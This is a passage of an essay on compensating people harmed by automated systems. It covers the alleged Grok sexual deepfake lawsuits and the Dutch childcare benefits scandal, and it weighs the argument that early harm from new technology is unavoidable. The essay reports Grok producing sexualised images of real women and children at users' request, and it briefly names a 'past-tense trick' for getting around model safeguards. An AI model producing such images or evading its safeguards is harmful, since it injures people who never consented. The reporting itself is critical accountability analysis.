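Even a perfect restriction on new images would have left the old ones online. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes a complaint by the founder of MuslimGirl.com. She alleges that after she posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab, Grok posted sexualised versions at other users' request, including one without her hijab. She says that when she reported the pictures around 2 January, they disappeared from her own view but remained visible to everyone else. The police advised her to make her account private. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the company's first response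 hid the images from her without reducing the harm.

Nearly a year later, much of the legal action is unresolved:

- Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the British case as open. In October the regulator began deciding whether X had met its legal duties.
- The European Commission has not finished its own investigation, Vergnolle reports.
- Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, but such penalties normally go to the state.
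- People who say that Grok harmed them have brought their own suits. One proposed class action alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive images to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

Meanwhile the company has sued some of its users. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first suit, filed in July, accused a South Carolina man of making child sexual abuse material. AsiaOne counts at least three such suits and quotes the company as saying that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". Users who make such material deserve prosecution, but the company's explanation starts with the abusers and leaves out the decision to give everyone the tool.

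### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Redress can take a long time even when a government has admitted the wrong and set aside billions of euros for it, as in the Netherlands. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of cheating on childcare benefits. From 2013 it picked out risky applications with software that treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay the whole benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The software was only one cause, since officials also targeted whole groups of parents on thin evidence and courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule on repayment until October 2019.

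The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, shortly after promising each affected parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents have since received a full assessment of their case. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch parliament, gives the results up to the end of 2025:

| | |
|---|---|
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
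| Parents whom a quick first check had turned down but the full assessment recognised | 14,805 |
| Average payment after the full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Total cost of the redress programme | About €6.9 billion |
| Court orders to decide a case by a set date | 17,937 |
| Orders whose deadline the agency missed | 14,083 |

About 60 percent of recognised victims received exactly the minimum after the full assessment. Parents who had lost more, such as a home or a business, could apply for further damages, but by March 2026 the government had completed only about 3,300 of those cases. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) puts the number of applications at more than 20,000 by June. The original route, through an expert committee, would have taken at least another ten to twenty years to process them.

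The government therefore opened faster routes and hopes to finish paying parents by the end of 2027, but it may miss that date. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of the claims was completing about 300 a month in September but needed to complete at least 675.

The parents' children had to wait even longer for a court to recognise their claims. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to questions the Dutch MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put to the government (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). Some children of affected parents had also gone into care, and in September the government was still working on measures to help them (1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*,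 2026).

Evidence had been lost here too. Officials sometimes stopped a benefit because a parent had supposedly ignored a letter, and years later the state could not always prove it had sent one. For basic compensation, assessors relied heavily on the parent's own account. The newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation as a result. The minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejected the report, saying that postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. Even if NRC was right about some parents, requiring all of them to prove what officials had done years earlier would probably have excluded many real victims. Parents who want an individual calculation of larger losses still have to show a plausible link between the scandal and the damage.

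Some of the delay came from Dutch choices, such as assessing tens of thousands of families one by one. But the state had advantages that a chatbot company would lack. It knew who had received the benefit, it could draw on taxes, and parliament kept asking about progress. If it had only corrected its software and rules in 2019, later applicants would have been safer, but the earlier families would still have had the debts.

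### The defence that early harm is unavoidable

Defenders of rapid fixes can reply that every new technology harms some of its first users, and that the best a maker can do is learn quickly. OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2023. It wrote that laboratory research can't reveal every way people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real use is essential to making AI safer.

The invented example gives this reply some support. Suppose the company had first tried its chatbot on 1,000 people for 60 days. At a rate of one serious harm per million users per day, the expected number of victims would be 0.06, so the company would almost certainly find nothing. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a product, and in this example, fixing them a day sooner spares nine people. Delaying a useful product also hurts the people it would have helped.

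The defence is strongest for harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The past-tense trick for getting around a model's safeguards is a fair example, but the Grok images are not. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that when X users asked Grok to remove women's clothes, it would show the women in underwear or bikinis. In August The Verge reported that Grok's new video tool had depicted Taylor Swift topless without being asked for nudity. European law already required X to assess such risks, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". By January 2026 xAI had known of the problem, or had every reason to know, for more than seven months.

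The Dutch authorities were also warned. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on it. Palmen now runs the redress programme as a minister.

Consent could also make early harm easier to justify. Volunteers in a drug trial hear about the known risks, can leave when they like, and have an ethics committee to protect them. People who sign up to test unfinished software also accept some risk, though less formally. Most ChatGPT users in April 2025 had not agreed to anything like this, since they did not know that the model had changed. The Dutch parents could not opt out of the scoring if they wanted the benefit.

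The women in the Grok pictures had even less say, because many bore the risks of a product they weren't using. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that people made the images from ordinary photos posted online. Someone who posts a holiday picture has not consented to a sexualised copy of it, and the children depicted could not have consented in any case.

Even when nobody could have foreseen a harm, someone has to bear the loss. If each of the 600 people in the example lost $100,000, the total would be $60 million, or $6 for each of the chatbot's 10 million users. The company could easily spread that cost through its prices. If the 600 bear it themselves, it could ruin some of them, while later users enjoy a safer product partly because of what happened to those 600. Even if the company shouldn't be blamed for a harm it couldn't avoid, that is a poor reason to leave the whole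 cost with people who had no better chance of avoiding it.

The company might fairly object that its rivals learn from its mistakes without paying anything, but that is a reason to make the rivals contribute too.
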